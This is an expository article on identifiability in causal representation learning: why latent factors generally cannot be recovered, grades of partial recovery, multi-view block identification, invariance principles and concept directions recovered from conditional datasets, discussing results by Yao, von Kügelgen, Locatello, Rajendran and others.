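# Identifying some latent concepts without recovering all of them

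## What it means to recover a latent factor, and why full recovery is rare

A latent-variable model explains observed data by hidden quantities that generate them. Take a collection of images, each of a single object. Three numbers might account for most of the differences between the images: how elongated the object is (its shape), its hue (its colour), and how strongly light falls on it (its lighting). Each of these numbers is a latent factor. The scene and the camera turn them into thousands of pixel values, and anyone who studies the images has only the pixels. In symbols,

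X = f(Z),

where Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) collects the d latent factors, X is the observation, and f is the mixing function, which is unknown and usually nonlinear. Many versions add random noise to f(Z), but the main difficulty appears without it.

Could someone with unlimited images but no knowledge of f work back from X to Z? Biologists face this problem when they interpret the hidden coordinates of a gene-expression model as biological processes, as do researchers who look for meaningful quantities inside neural networks. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) distinguishes generation, which only requires a model to reproduce the distribution of X, from understanding, which requires its hidden variables to be the right ones. Two models can produce equally good images from quite different hidden variables, so generating data well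 doesn't show that a model has recovered Z.

Statisticians call the missing property identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when two different parameter settings never give the same distribution of observations. This is a property of the model and its assumptions, so neither a better training algorithm nor more data of the same kind can supply it. In their example, a computer simulates a coin flip by drawing a Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the settings (1, 2) and (10, 20) give the same probability, and no number of flips can distinguish them. The model is still partially identifiable, because the flips determine the ratio but not μ and σ themselves.

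The strict definition is too strong for latent factors, because it doesn't matter whether hue comes first or second in the list, or whether it is measured in degrees or radians. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) therefore uses a relaxed definition, under which all models that fit the same data must agree up to a specified ambiguity, called the indeterminacy. Take any invertible map m of the latent space to itself, replace Z with m(Z), and replace f with f∘m⁻¹, which first undoes m and then applies f. The observations do not change, because f(m⁻¹(m(Z))) = f(Z). If the new factors and the new mixing function still satisfy every assumption of the model, we cannot tell them apart from the originals using the data. The indeterminacy is the set of all such maps m. Extra assumptions and extra kinds of data shrink this set, and a quantity is identifiable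 when no map left in the set changes it.

### A rotation that no data can detect

The classic failure needs only two factors. Suppose that elongation Z₁ and hue Z₂, suitably standardised, are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin. Now rotate the latent plane by an angle θ:

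Z₁′ = cos θ · Z₁ − sin θ · Z₂
Z₂′ = sin θ · Z₁ + cos θ · Z₂

Each new variable has variance cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. Their covariance is sin θ cos θ − sin θ cos θ = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old pair. A model that uses Z′ as its factors, with a mixing function that rotates back before applying f, generates the same images with the same frequencies. At θ = 45° its first factor is (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2. Increasing that factor while holding the other fixed makes the object longer and changes its hue at the same time.

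If f is linear and invertible and at most one factor is Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA), the classical method for separating independent sources from their mixtures, recovers the factors up to their order and scale. ICA relies on the fact that rotation changes most non-Gaussian densities. Gaussian densities have circular contours, so rotation leaves them unchanged.

That escape closes once f may be any smooth invertible function. Gresele and colleagues describe a map that carries the rotation over to independent factors of other shapes. It converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching Gaussian value, rotates, and then reverses the two conversions:

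a = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F,

where F applies each factor's cumulative distribution function, Φ does the same for the Gaussian, and R is the rotation. The factors come out mixed and their distribution comes out unchanged. In a linear model the map gives itself away, because it bends the latent space. A nonlinear f simply absorbs the bend.

A construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s builds false factors directly from the observations. It keeps one observed variable, x₁, unchanged and replaces a second, x₂, with its percentile among cases with the same x₁, P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). This percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes that if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could pass for an independent component, a consequence it calls absurd. In the image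 example, the brightness of one corner pixel would qualify as a latent factor.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the space of mixing functions, and they gave a way to construct families of these solutions. They also proved that the solution is unique up to a rotation when there are two factors, the mixing function is conformal (it preserves angles locally), and some further assumptions hold.

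Two decades later, many researchers hoped that neural networks could nevertheless learn "disentangled" representations, with one coordinate per factor, from unlabelled data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general. Given two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps turn them into new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on every original factor almost everywhere. A representation that perfectly separates the original factors therefore completely entangles the new ones, and it is impossible to tell from the data which set is real.

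The proof covers arbitrary generating processes, but Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure a learner could exploit through inductive biases, meaning preferences built into the model or its training. They therefore also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods based on the variational autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a few latent coordinates and then reconstructs it), with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each. Seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without ground-truth labels. The experiment covers only particular methods on fairly simple images, but the theorem is not limited to these, so a newer architecture can get around its conclusion only by adding some further assumption or information.

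### What the usual remedies cost

One remedy is to restrict f, but it is hard to find a restriction strong enough to exclude false factors and weak enough to allow realistic mixing. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of partial derivatives of f is orthogonal everywhere, f can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, so this assumption rules out nonlinear mixing.

Another remedy is an auxiliary variable: something observed alongside X, such as the time segment or the country a sample came from, which changes the distribution of the factors while f stays the same. A proof sketch by Hyvärinen and colleagues makes both the mechanism and the price visible. Suppose that in segment τ each factor is independent of the others and has log-density

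log p_τ(z_i) = b_i(z_i) + λ_{τ,i} q_i(z_i),

apart from a constant. Here b_i and q_i are fixed functions, and only the weight λ_{τ,i} changes from segment to segment. The log-density of the images contains an awkward extra term that comes from the unknown f, but this term is the same in every segment. Subtract the log-density of segment 0 from that of segment τ and the term disappears. What remains is

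Σ_i (λ_{τ,i} − λ_{0,i}) q_i(z_i).

Every segment after the first thus supplies one linear equation in the d quantities q_i(z_i). If there are d such equations and their matrix of weights has full rank, the data determine those quantities up to a linear map, and linear ICA can then separate them. Three factors therefore require four segments, while a thousand require 1,001 segments across which the factors' distributions shift in a thousand linearly independent ways. Even then, this method recovers each factor only through its function q_i. If the segments differ only in the variance of Gaussian factors, q_i is the square, so the sign of every factor is lost.

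Interventions are more direct. An experimenter disturbs one latent factor and leaves the mechanisms behind the others alone, as a photographer does by dimming the lamp. Interventions can also reveal the causal graph, which shows which factors influence which others. The number of interventions needed also grows with the number of factors. According to results reviewed by Moran and Aragam, recovering the causal graph takes at least one intervention on each latent factor, even when f is linear. Without a parametric model of the factors, the theorems they cite require two interventions per factor, each of which cuts the factor off from its usual causes.

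A laboratory that can switch off chosen genes may be able to meet this requirement for a modest number of factors. For photographs gathered from the web it looks hopeless, since nobody has a complete list of the factors, let alone a way to intervene on each. Many users also don't need every factor, yet someone who cares only about hue must still collect variation in shape, lighting and everything else that affects the pixels. Moran and Aragam remark that identifying certain functions of the model's parameters may be enough in practice, which is a weaker target than full recovery.

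### Grades of recovery

Ẑ denotes a learned representation computed from the image alone. The table lists four standards it might meet, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | Relation to the true factors | In the image example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by factor | Ẑ_i = c_i · Z_π(i), with c_i ≠ 0 and π a reordering | One coordinate is hue, one elongation, one lighting; their order and units are arbitrary |
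| Linear | Ẑ = LZ + b, with L an invertible matrix | Every coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of elongation, hue and lighting |
| Block by block | Ẑ_B = h(Z_B), with h invertible | Two coordinates jointly carry elongation and hue, possibly scrambled, and nothing about lighting |
| One concept's evaluation map | ĉ(x) = k · A f⁻¹(x) + b, with k ≠ 0 | One number tracks how warm the picture looks, a weighted sum of hue and lighting; the rest stays undetermined |

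The standard in linear ICA is to recover each factor up to rescaling. Nonlinear theories usually guarantee only that Ẑ_i = ψ_i(Z_π(i)), where each ψ_i is an invertible function of a single variable. Gresele and colleagues point out that independence cannot rule out such functions, because stretching the scale of hue, for example, does not make it depend on shape. Moran and Aragam use the word "disentangled" only for recovery of this form.

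Linear recovery leaves lighting mixed into every coordinate, but the recovered factors differ from the true ones only by a linear map and a shift, so a user with some labelled examples of hue could find hue by ordinary linear regression.

The third grade recovers a group of factors as a whole but need not separate the factors within it. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines a function as block-identifying a group of factors when its output contains "all and only" the information about them, which means that an invertible map, possibly a strongly nonlinear one, connects the output to the group. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the block standard as weaker than the factor-by-factor one but often more realistic. Its formula divides all the factors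 into blocks and recovers every block, while the definition that Yao and colleagues use can apply to a single block, whatever happens to the other factors. If every block contains only one factor, the block standard is the same as the factor-by-factor one.

Linear recovery and block recovery, in the middle of the table, are not strictly ordered because neither implies the other. Linear recovery can mix lighting into the coordinates for shape, which block recovery does not allow, while under block recovery h may be nonlinear. Block recovery is more useful when the user needs to keep a nuisance factor out, and linear recovery when the user needs to read off a quantity with a simple regression.

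*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran et al., 2024) defines the last grade of recovery. It models a concept as a linear map A applied to the latent factors, so the concept's value for an observation x is A f⁻¹(x). For warmth, A would be a row of three weights with a zero for elongation. The aim is to recover the function x ↦ A f⁻¹(x), called the evaluation map, up to a linear change of scale, while the rest of f⁻¹ stays unknown. Two models may then give completely different values for elongation but matching values for warmth, up to that change of scale. The number of datasets needed depends on the number n of chosen concepts instead of the number of factors, and n + 2 datasets can be enough.

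If a concept has several dimensions, k in the table becomes an invertible matrix, and the individual axes within the concept can't be identified. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reaches a similar standard for a family of linear prediction tasks whose weight vectors all lie in one low-dimensional subspace. The tasks determine the subspace, but any rotation of its axes fits equally well.

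Recovering the full latent space linearly would also recover every linear concept, since AZ = AL⁻¹(Ẑ − b). But without labels, nobody would know which weighted sum of the learned coordinates represented warmth. A method that targets warmth uses data chosen for that concept, so it recovers less of the latent space, but the part it recovers is known to represent warmth.

### Distances, bounds and scores

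Distances between data points can be worth recovering, as well as coordinates. The rotation above changes both coordinates of almost every image but preserves the distance between any two images in the latent plane. Nonlinear maps generally do not preserve straight-line distances. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with gene-expression data in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*. When they retrained a model from scratch, it found similar clusters of cells but placed them at different distances from one another.

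Their remedy is to decode a path between two latent points into data space and measure its length there. Models that fit the same distribution produce the same surface in data space, so the shortest path along that surface has the same length in all of them, whatever coordinates each model uses. Angles and volumes measured this way are also identifiable. The theorem requires no labels, but it does require a smooth decoder that never maps two latent points to the same observation. Variational autoencoders need not satisfy this condition, although the method gave more reliable distances in experiments on two of them. The results also depend on how distance is measured in data space. If it is measured by pixel difference, dimming the lamp may count as a larger change than turning a ball into an egg. The distance alone also does not show which factor changed.

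Economists use "partial identification" differently, to mean that the data confine a parameter to a range. If 80% of people answer a survey and half of those say yes, the share of the whole population that would say yes is between 40% and 60%, because the other 20% could all have said yes or all have said no. Theorems on latent factors usually show instead that the data determine some factors, blocks or directions exactly, up to the stated indeterminacy, and do not cover the rest.

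Experiments in this field mostly report two scores, both of which require data whose true factors are known. R² is the share of the variance in a true factor that a regression on the learned representation can predict. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than guessing the factor's average. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each learned coordinate with a different true factor and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs, using the matching that makes this average highest. For the 45° rotation, a linear regression on both coordinates gives an R² of 1 for hue, but the MCC is only about 0.71. Either score can therefore mislead a reader who does not know which grade of recovery the experiment was testing.

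## Recovering what several views share

Suppose a photographer takes two pictures of every object and changes the lamp in between. Elongation and hue stay the same within each pair, while lighting differs. Under some further assumptions, this pairing is enough to recover elongation and hue as a block, with no lighting mixed in, even though nobody has labelled the pictures or measured any factor. Unpaired pictures would not determine any of the three factors.

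Each picture in a pair is a view. Content means the factors that a set of views shares, and style means whatever else enters a view. Both terms are relative to the chosen set. If the photographer left the lamp alone and swapped the object for a longer one of the same hue, then hue and lighting would be content and elongation would be style. A factor that is style for one pair of views may therefore still matter a great deal to a user.

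### Why alignment and entropy isolate the content

Yao and colleagues train an encoder g_k for each view k. The encoder is a network that turns the view into a point in the unit cube (0,1)^|C|, where |C| is the number of content factors. Training minimises

L = Σ_{k<k′} E‖g_k(x_k) − g_k′(x_k′)‖ − Σ_k H(g_k(x_k)).

The first sum is the alignment term, the average distance between the encoders' outputs for views of the same object. H is differential entropy, which measures how widely a continuous quantity is spread. On the unit cube, H is at most 0, and only the uniform distribution reaches 0. The loss therefore can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only if the outputs match for every pair of views and are uniformly distributed over the cube.

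The arithmetic is easy in a smaller case where every object has the same elongation, so that hue is the only content factor. The lighting in the two pictures is independent, and each encoder outputs one number. Below, a factor's "percentile" is its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, and this rank is uniformly distributed.

| What both encoders output | Alignment term | Entropy per view | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
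| A constant | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| Half the percentile of hue | 0 | −0.69 | 1.39 |
| The percentile of lighting | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The percentile of hue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alignment and entropy together isolate hue, but neither is enough alone. With only alignment, the learned representation could be a constant, a failure that researchers call collapse, and with only entropy it could be the percentile of lighting, which is spread as evenly as the percentile of hue.

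The general proof has three steps. The first shows that a loss of zero can be reached by inverting each mixing function, keeping the content factors, and applying Darmois's percentile construction to them. Because the construction starts here from the true factors rather than raw observations, it only makes their distribution uniform.

The next step shows that the encoders do not depend on style. If the first picture's encoder responded to lighting at some point, it would also respond throughout a small region around that point, because it is smooth. Changing the lighting slightly within that region while keeping the second picture fixed would change the first output but not the second. The two outputs would then disagree with positive probability, so the alignment term would be above zero. An encoder at the minimum therefore depends only on content, which means g_k(x_k) = h_k(z_C) for some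 smooth function h_k.

The last step is to show that h_k loses no information about the content. Yao and colleagues use a result by Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), which implies that a smooth function of this kind must be invertible if it turns the density of the content into a uniform one. The content is therefore block-identified.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each view has a smooth mixing function f_k with a smooth inverse, so the view determines every factor that enters it.
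- The factors are continuous, and their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere.
- The views share the content values exactly, and |C| is known.
- The encoders are smooth and reach the global minimum of the loss, which presupposes unlimited data.

The factors may be correlated or cause one another, and the views may have entirely different mixing functions. The density condition only excludes exact dependence between factors. If lighting were an exact function of hue, it could not change while hue stayed fixed, and the argument that removes style would fail.

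The smoothness assumption excludes a real failure. Let u be the percentile of hue, and let both encoders output 1 − |2u − 1|, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The output is uniform and agrees across views, so the loss is zero, but the hues at u and 1 − u receive the same value. The theorem excludes these encoders because their output has a corner at u = ½ and so is not smooth. Networks made of piecewise-linear units, which Yao and colleagues use in their numerical test, can represent such a corner, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover them.

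### From augmented images to many partial views

This line of work began as an explanation of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by treating two altered copies of an image as a pair. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) models a crop, flip or colour distortion as a change to the latent factors. The original image is f(c, s), and the altered copy is f(c, s̃), with the same content c and some of the style redrawn. Content may influence style, but not the reverse. Earlier theories of paired data mostly assumed that the factors were independent and that each had some chance of changing, and they aimed to recover every factor separately. In this model the content never changes, so it can only be recovered as a block.

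They proved this for generative models, for invertible encoders, and for encoders that need not be invertible but train with an entropy term. The last case is closest to common practice. SimCLR, a widely used method, minimises a loss called InfoNCE, which pulls together the representations of two copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. The first effect acts as an alignment term, and the second estimates entropy when there are many images to compare. The theorem therefore gives a reason why such training keeps some properties of an image and drops others. The choice of alterations also determines what counts as content. If the alterations distort colour, hue counts as style, even if a user later needs it.

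*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to pairs whose members have different mixing functions, such as an image and its caption. According to Yao and colleagues, its theorem requires the factors that belong to only one modality, such as the phrasing of a caption, to be independent of all the others. Yao and colleagues drop this requirement, allow any number of views, and let each view depend on its own subset of the factors. A pair of augmented images fits their model if the redrawn style s̃ counts as an additional factor that affects only the second image.

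Weakly supervised pairs are another special case. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume independent factors and form the second image by changing some of the first image's factors. Their algorithm averages the two images' encodings along the coordinates it treats as unchanged, and trains a variational autoencoder to reconstruct both images. Averaging enforces alignment, and reconstruction serves the same purpose as entropy, because a decoder cannot rebuild an image from an encoding that has dropped one of its factors.

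With enough altered copies, the blocks shrink to single factors. Suppose an image has three factors, elongation, hue and lighting, and we make three copies, each with a different factor changed. The copies with new elongation and new hue share only their lighting, so lighting is a content block of size one. Ahuja and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this type for d factors and d copies, where any d − 1 of the copies share exactly one factor.

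### Combining blocks

K views have 2^K − K − 1 subsets of two or more views, or 11 subsets for four views and 1,013 for ten. Training new encoders for every subset soon becomes impractical as K grows, so Yao and colleagues prove a second theorem with one encoder per view. For each subset, a binary mask selects the coordinates that must agree.

In this version, maximising the entropy of the representation itself would push it towards a uniform distribution on a cube. The coordinates of that distribution are independent, so they could not separately represent correlated factors. Yao and colleagues therefore pass the representation through an additional learned function and maximise the entropy of the result. They also reward masks for selecting as many coordinates as possible, so in theory they don't need to know the size of each block. They acknowledge that this objective is hard to optimise,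 and suggest treating the block sizes as settings to tune.

Once the blocks are available, three rules generate new ones. Let C₁ and C₂ be the sets of factors in two recovered blocks.

| New block | Condition |
|---|---|
| Intersection, C₁ ∩ C₂ | None |
| Complement, C₁ \ C₂ | It is independent of C₁ ∩ C₂ |
| Union, C₁ ∪ C₂ | C₁ ∩ C₂, C₁ \ C₂ and C₂ \ C₁ are mutually independent |

The intersection rule follows from the first theorem. Treat the two learned representations as two new views, and align them.

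Complements are harder to recover. Suppose one block contains hue and lighting, another contains only hue, and the user wants lighting. Lighting plus hue would complete the first block just as well as lighting, so alignment can't distinguish them. If lighting is known to be independent of hue, the sum is ruled out because it varies with hue. When only one factor is left over, independence is enough to identify it up to a monotone function. At each fixed hue, any candidate must be a monotone function of lighting, and since neither the candidate's distribution nor lighting's changes with hue, that function must be the same at every hue.

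For two or more leftover factors, independence does not seem to be enough. If the leftover factors are two independent standard Gaussians, rotating them by an angle that depends on hue gives a pair with the same Gaussian distribution at every hue. The rotated pair is therefore still independent of hue, but it is no longer a function of the original pair alone. The complement rule needs a further condition to exclude these rotations. Yao and colleagues derive the rule from a theorem by Lyu and colleagues (2021), and their statement of the rule lists only independence.

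The union rule is stricter than some users need. Concatenating the two learned blocks gives all the information about the union and nothing else, with no independence condition. However, the factors in the overlap then appear twice, so the result has more coordinates than there are factors and does not meet the formal definition of block-identified.

The example that runs through the paper has six factors and four views:

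- View 1 depends on factors 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- View 2 depends on factors 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.
- View 3 depends on factors 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.
- View 4 depends on factors 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6.

The 11 subsets of views have these factors in common:

| Views | Shared factors |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
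| 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 6 |
| All four | 1, 2 |

Factors 1 and 2 appear in every row, so every intersection keeps both, every complement removes both, and no union can separate them. The rules can therefore recover them only as a pair, and the two may be mixed together.

The block recovered from views 1, 2 and 3 contains factors 1, 2 and 3. Removing factors 1 and 2 leaves factor 3 alone, if factor 3 is independent of them jointly. Removing them also isolates factor 5 from views 1, 2 and 4, factor 4 from views 1, 3 and 4, and factor 6 from views 2, 3 and 4, if each of these factors is also independent of factors 1 and 2 jointly. If factor 1 causes factor 3, the block {1, 2, 3} is still recoverable, but factor 3 can't be separated from the other two.

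This helps in choosing what to measure next. Suppose age and body weight both affect all four of a patient's medical tests. A fifth test that also depends on both will not separate age from weight, but one that depends only on age will, because intersecting its factors with that pair leaves only age. Sparse connections between factors and observations allow similar set operations without paired views.

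### How well trained encoders recover the blocks

Yao and colleagues tested this example numerically. They passed six Gaussian factors through four randomly initialised invertible networks and trained the encoders for 100,000 steps under each of three random seeds. When the factors were independent, R² was close to 1 for content and close to 0 for style in every subset of views. The folding described above would have lowered the content scores, so training seems to have avoided it. When the factors were correlated, content also predicted style, which complicates the scoring. The test supports the derivation, but the simulated data satisfy nearly all of the theorem's conditions by design.

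A second experiment used rendered scenes, each with a coloured object under a coloured spotlight. The three views were an image, an altered version of it, and a caption for the original. The two images shared the object's shape and the background colour, the original image and its caption shared the shape and the object's position, and all three shared only the shape. A single training run matched the performance that von Kügelgen and colleagues had reported for pairs of images and that Daunhawer and colleagues had reported for images with captions. In the main comparison, however, Yao and colleagues gave the encoders the coordinates of each content block, information that nobody could supply for real captions.

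The third experiment tested recovery of single factors instead of blocks. It compared the method with Ada-GVAE, an algorithm from Locatello, Poole and colleagues, on image pairs that differed in a random subset of ten factors. The images came from MPI-3D complex, which contains real-world images of complex shapes, and 3DIdent, which contains renderings of a teapot. The score, DCI disentanglement, is 1 when each learned coordinate is informative about only one factor.

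| Dataset | Yao and colleagues | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| MPI-3D complex | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 3DIdent | 0.30 | 0.09 |

In theory, both methods should achieve recovery, so the gap must come from how they are trained. Yao and colleagues suggest that Ada-GVAE does worse because it has to reconstruct complicated images, while their method only compares encodings. But the two methods also used different encoder networks, so the experiment does not show that reconstruction is the cause. Even the better scores are far from 1, and they come from datasets whose factors are independent by construction.

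### Single factors from modalities that share only some

Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, aim to recover each factor separately rather than in blocks, whether several modalities depend on it or only one does. In their setting, as in the medical example, each modality depends on some of the factors, and different groups of modalities share different factors.

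The method first recovers the shared blocks. This requires each factor to affect the observations in its own direction and extreme factor values to produce extreme observations. Causal arrows may run from shared factors to modality-specific ones but not back, and factors in different modalities must satisfy independence conditions.

The step from blocks to single factors uses the causal graph. The theorem assumes that if a model mixes the factors within a modality, the learned graph gains arrows between that modality's factors and those of modalities with which it shares nothing. It also assumes that the learned graph has no more of these arrows than the true graph. Together, these assumptions rule out mixing, so each learned factor must be an invertible function of one true factor. Since the number of arrows in the true graph is unknown, the method penalizes arrows to look for the sparsest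 graph that fits the data.

Another condition narrows the result considerably. Each modality must have a partner so that the two have no factors in common and no third modality shares factors with both. This means no factor can enter every modality, which excludes factors 1 and 2 in the four-view example. If there are only two modalities, they can't satisfy the condition if they share any factor.

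Benhamza and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with two, three and four modalities, and on Daunhawer and colleagues' dataset of captioned scenes. The captioned scenes violate the condition because the images and captions both give the object's shape. The table compares the new method with Yao and colleagues' method.

| Data | R², Benhamza and colleagues | R², Yao and colleagues | MCC, Benhamza and colleagues | MCC, Yao and colleagues |
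|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two modalities | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Three modalities | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Four modalities | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Images and captions | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

R² is higher for the new method, so its representation contains more information about the factors. MCC, the score for individual factors, is nearly the same for both methods. This is weak support for a theorem whose advantage over earlier ones is separating individual factors, although MCC can also be below 1 when a method separates the factors perfectly but stretches their scales. On simulated gene-expression data, the new method scored an MCC of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the best of the other methods.

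### Inexact sharing and views that lose information

The multi-view theorem assumes that views share content values exactly and that each view determines all the factors behind it, and both assumptions look doubtful for real data.

If every factor drifts a little between the two pictures, no factor is exactly shared, so the content set is empty and the theorem guarantees nothing. Training may still give sensible results. The entropy term rewards all evenly spread coordinates equally, so the alignment term should favour the factors that drift least. However, this argument concerns only the loss and does not bound how much drift is tolerable.

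An experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that small mismatches in the shared values affect recovery. They used three images per sample from Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered objects. To create a partner image, they drew new values for some factors and searched a finite dataset for the closest match, so the "shared" values were slightly off. The object's shape, which takes only a few discrete values, scored a perfect 1.00. When only hues were supposed to change, the object's three rotation angles should have been shared content, but they scored just 0.25 to 0.27. When only positions changed, R² was 0.92 for the background's hue and 0.32 for the object's. Yao and colleagues attribute the weak scores to the imperfect matches, but they did not vary the size of the mismatch, so imperfect optimisation remains a possible explanation.

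Noise is harmless if it can count as one more style factor, which requires the view to determine both the content and the noise. Ordinary camera noise doesn't meet this requirement. An image with D pixels and independent noise on each depends on D noise values and d latent factors, and its D pixel values cannot in general determine all D + d unknowns.

Captions lose information differently. A caption may place a hare at the middle left of the picture, which gives its region but not its exact position. Any output on which the two encoders agree exactly can then depend only on the region. Such an output takes only a few distinct values, so its differential entropy is −∞ and perfect agreement gives an infinite loss. The theorem no longer applies, but the argument still indicates that matching the two views can recover only the region.

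Benhamza and colleagues present their theorem as less restrictive here, because their mixing functions only have to be injective (no two settings of the factors give the same observation) and a modality may have more observed variables than factors. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because von Kügelgen and colleagues already allow far more pixels than factors by treating the possible images as a low-dimensional surface on which f is invertible. Both approaches require each view to preserve all the information about the factors that enter it.

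### From shared values to other invariances

Paired views require two observations of the same object. Many studies have only unpaired collections, such as photographs from two separate studios. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) argues that the logic of paired views extends to such data, because matching values are just one kind of invariance.

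| Data | What stays the same for the content |
|---|---|
| Paired views | The value in each sample |
| Environments | The distribution |
| Time series with interventions | The distribution of the next state given the present one |
| Several prediction tasks | The set of factors that the tasks depend on |

Their theorem, like the earlier argument, requires the learned representation to respect the invariance and retain all the information about the invariant factors. If it does both, those factors are block-identified, and several invariances can isolate several blocks at once. The learner must know which observations each invariance connects. Yao and colleagues present 30 published results as special cases, though they exclude proofs based on auxiliary variables.

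The factors outside every invariant block are generally not identifiable. Recovering them requires at least that the encoder lose no information and that the invariant factors be independent of the varying ones, which is close to the condition in the complement rule.

The definition of invariance requires that the invariance fail for any smooth function that depends on a factor outside the block. For paired values, this follows from the argument that removed lighting. This requirement is much harder to meet for distributions. Suppose lighting is Gaussian with variance 1 in both studios, with mean 0 in the first and mean 1 in the second. The distribution of lighting differs between the studios, but the distribution of (lighting − ½)² is the same in both, so an encoder could output that quantity without breaking the invariance. A shift in the mean is therefore not enough to mark lighting as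 a varying factor. Unpaired data are easier to collect, but the environments have to differ in richer ways.

The environments must differ enough, but the difference need not come from a real causal intervention. Yao and colleagues showed this with a simulated chain in which factor 1 causes factor 2 and factor 2 causes factor 3. They replaced factor 2 with a fresh draw from a new distribution but let factor 3 continue to depend on the old value. This change, which they call a "nintervention", cuts factor 2 off from its own effect, which no physical intervention does. It leaves the distributions of factors 1 and 3 unchanged, and an autoencoder trained to match distributions across the two datasets recovered both, with R² of 0.86 and 0.87, against 0.07 for factor 2. Invariance was enough to find these two factors, but learning which factors cause which often still takes causal assumptions.

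Yao and colleagues also applied the principle to real videos, each showing three ants that sometimes groom one another. They used a classifier trained on a partly annotated set of frames to estimate how exposure to a chemical changes grooming. They added a penalty on differences in the classifier's error between experiments, to favour features that work equally well in all of them. When only some experiments had annotations, the best penalty strength reduced the average bias in the estimated effect, over 20 training runs, from 100% to 20% of the true effect. A much stronger penalty made the results worse. The improvement shows that the penalty is useful, but it cannot confirm that the classifier recovered an invariant block, because the true latent factors of the videos are unknown.

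## Recovering concept directions from conditional data

Paired views recover whatever the pictures in a pair have in common, which may not be what a user wants to know. Suppose the user wants to measure how warm each picture looks but has only a large collection of existing photographs. Nobody can photograph the objects again, but someone can pick out the warm pictures. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* that a few sets of pictures selected this way can determine the warmth of every picture, no matter how many other factors affect the pixels. Their paper is the conference version of *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, which supplied the definition of a concept's evaluation map above.

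### Concepts and noisy filters

In this theory, the mixing function f must be injective and differentiable but can otherwise be any nonlinear function, and the latent factors can have any density p.

An atom is a concept whose linear map A gives a single number. A vector a of d weights specifies the atom, and its value for a picture is the weighted sum u = ⟨a, Z⟩. If the factors are elongation, hue and lighting, in that order, elongation is the atom (1, 0, 0) and warmth might be (0, 0.6, 0.4). "Warm, elongated objects" is a two-dimensional concept whose matrix A has these two vectors as its rows. The atoms must be linearly independent, so no atom can be a weighted sum of the others.

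Conditional datasets come from a noisy filter. Someone estimates the warmth of each picture with an error ε that doesn't depend on the picture, and keeps the picture if the estimate equals a target b. If q is the density of the error, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the pictures that remain:

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − ⟨a, z⟩).

The theorem takes q to be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². A picture whose true warmth is one standard deviation from the target is then 61% as likely to pass the filter as one exactly on target, and a picture two standard deviations away is 14% as likely. A filter on several atoms uses the product of one such Gaussian term per atom. The noise makes the model more realistic, since people judge warmth imperfectly. It also avoids conditioning on an exact value, which a continuous quantity takes with probability zero.

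The filter can also change the distribution of the other factors. If most warm pictures in the collection show beaches, beaches will be more common after filtering. An intervention on warmth would break that association, but filtering existing pictures preserves it, and the theorem allows for this.

### What the theorem leaves undetermined

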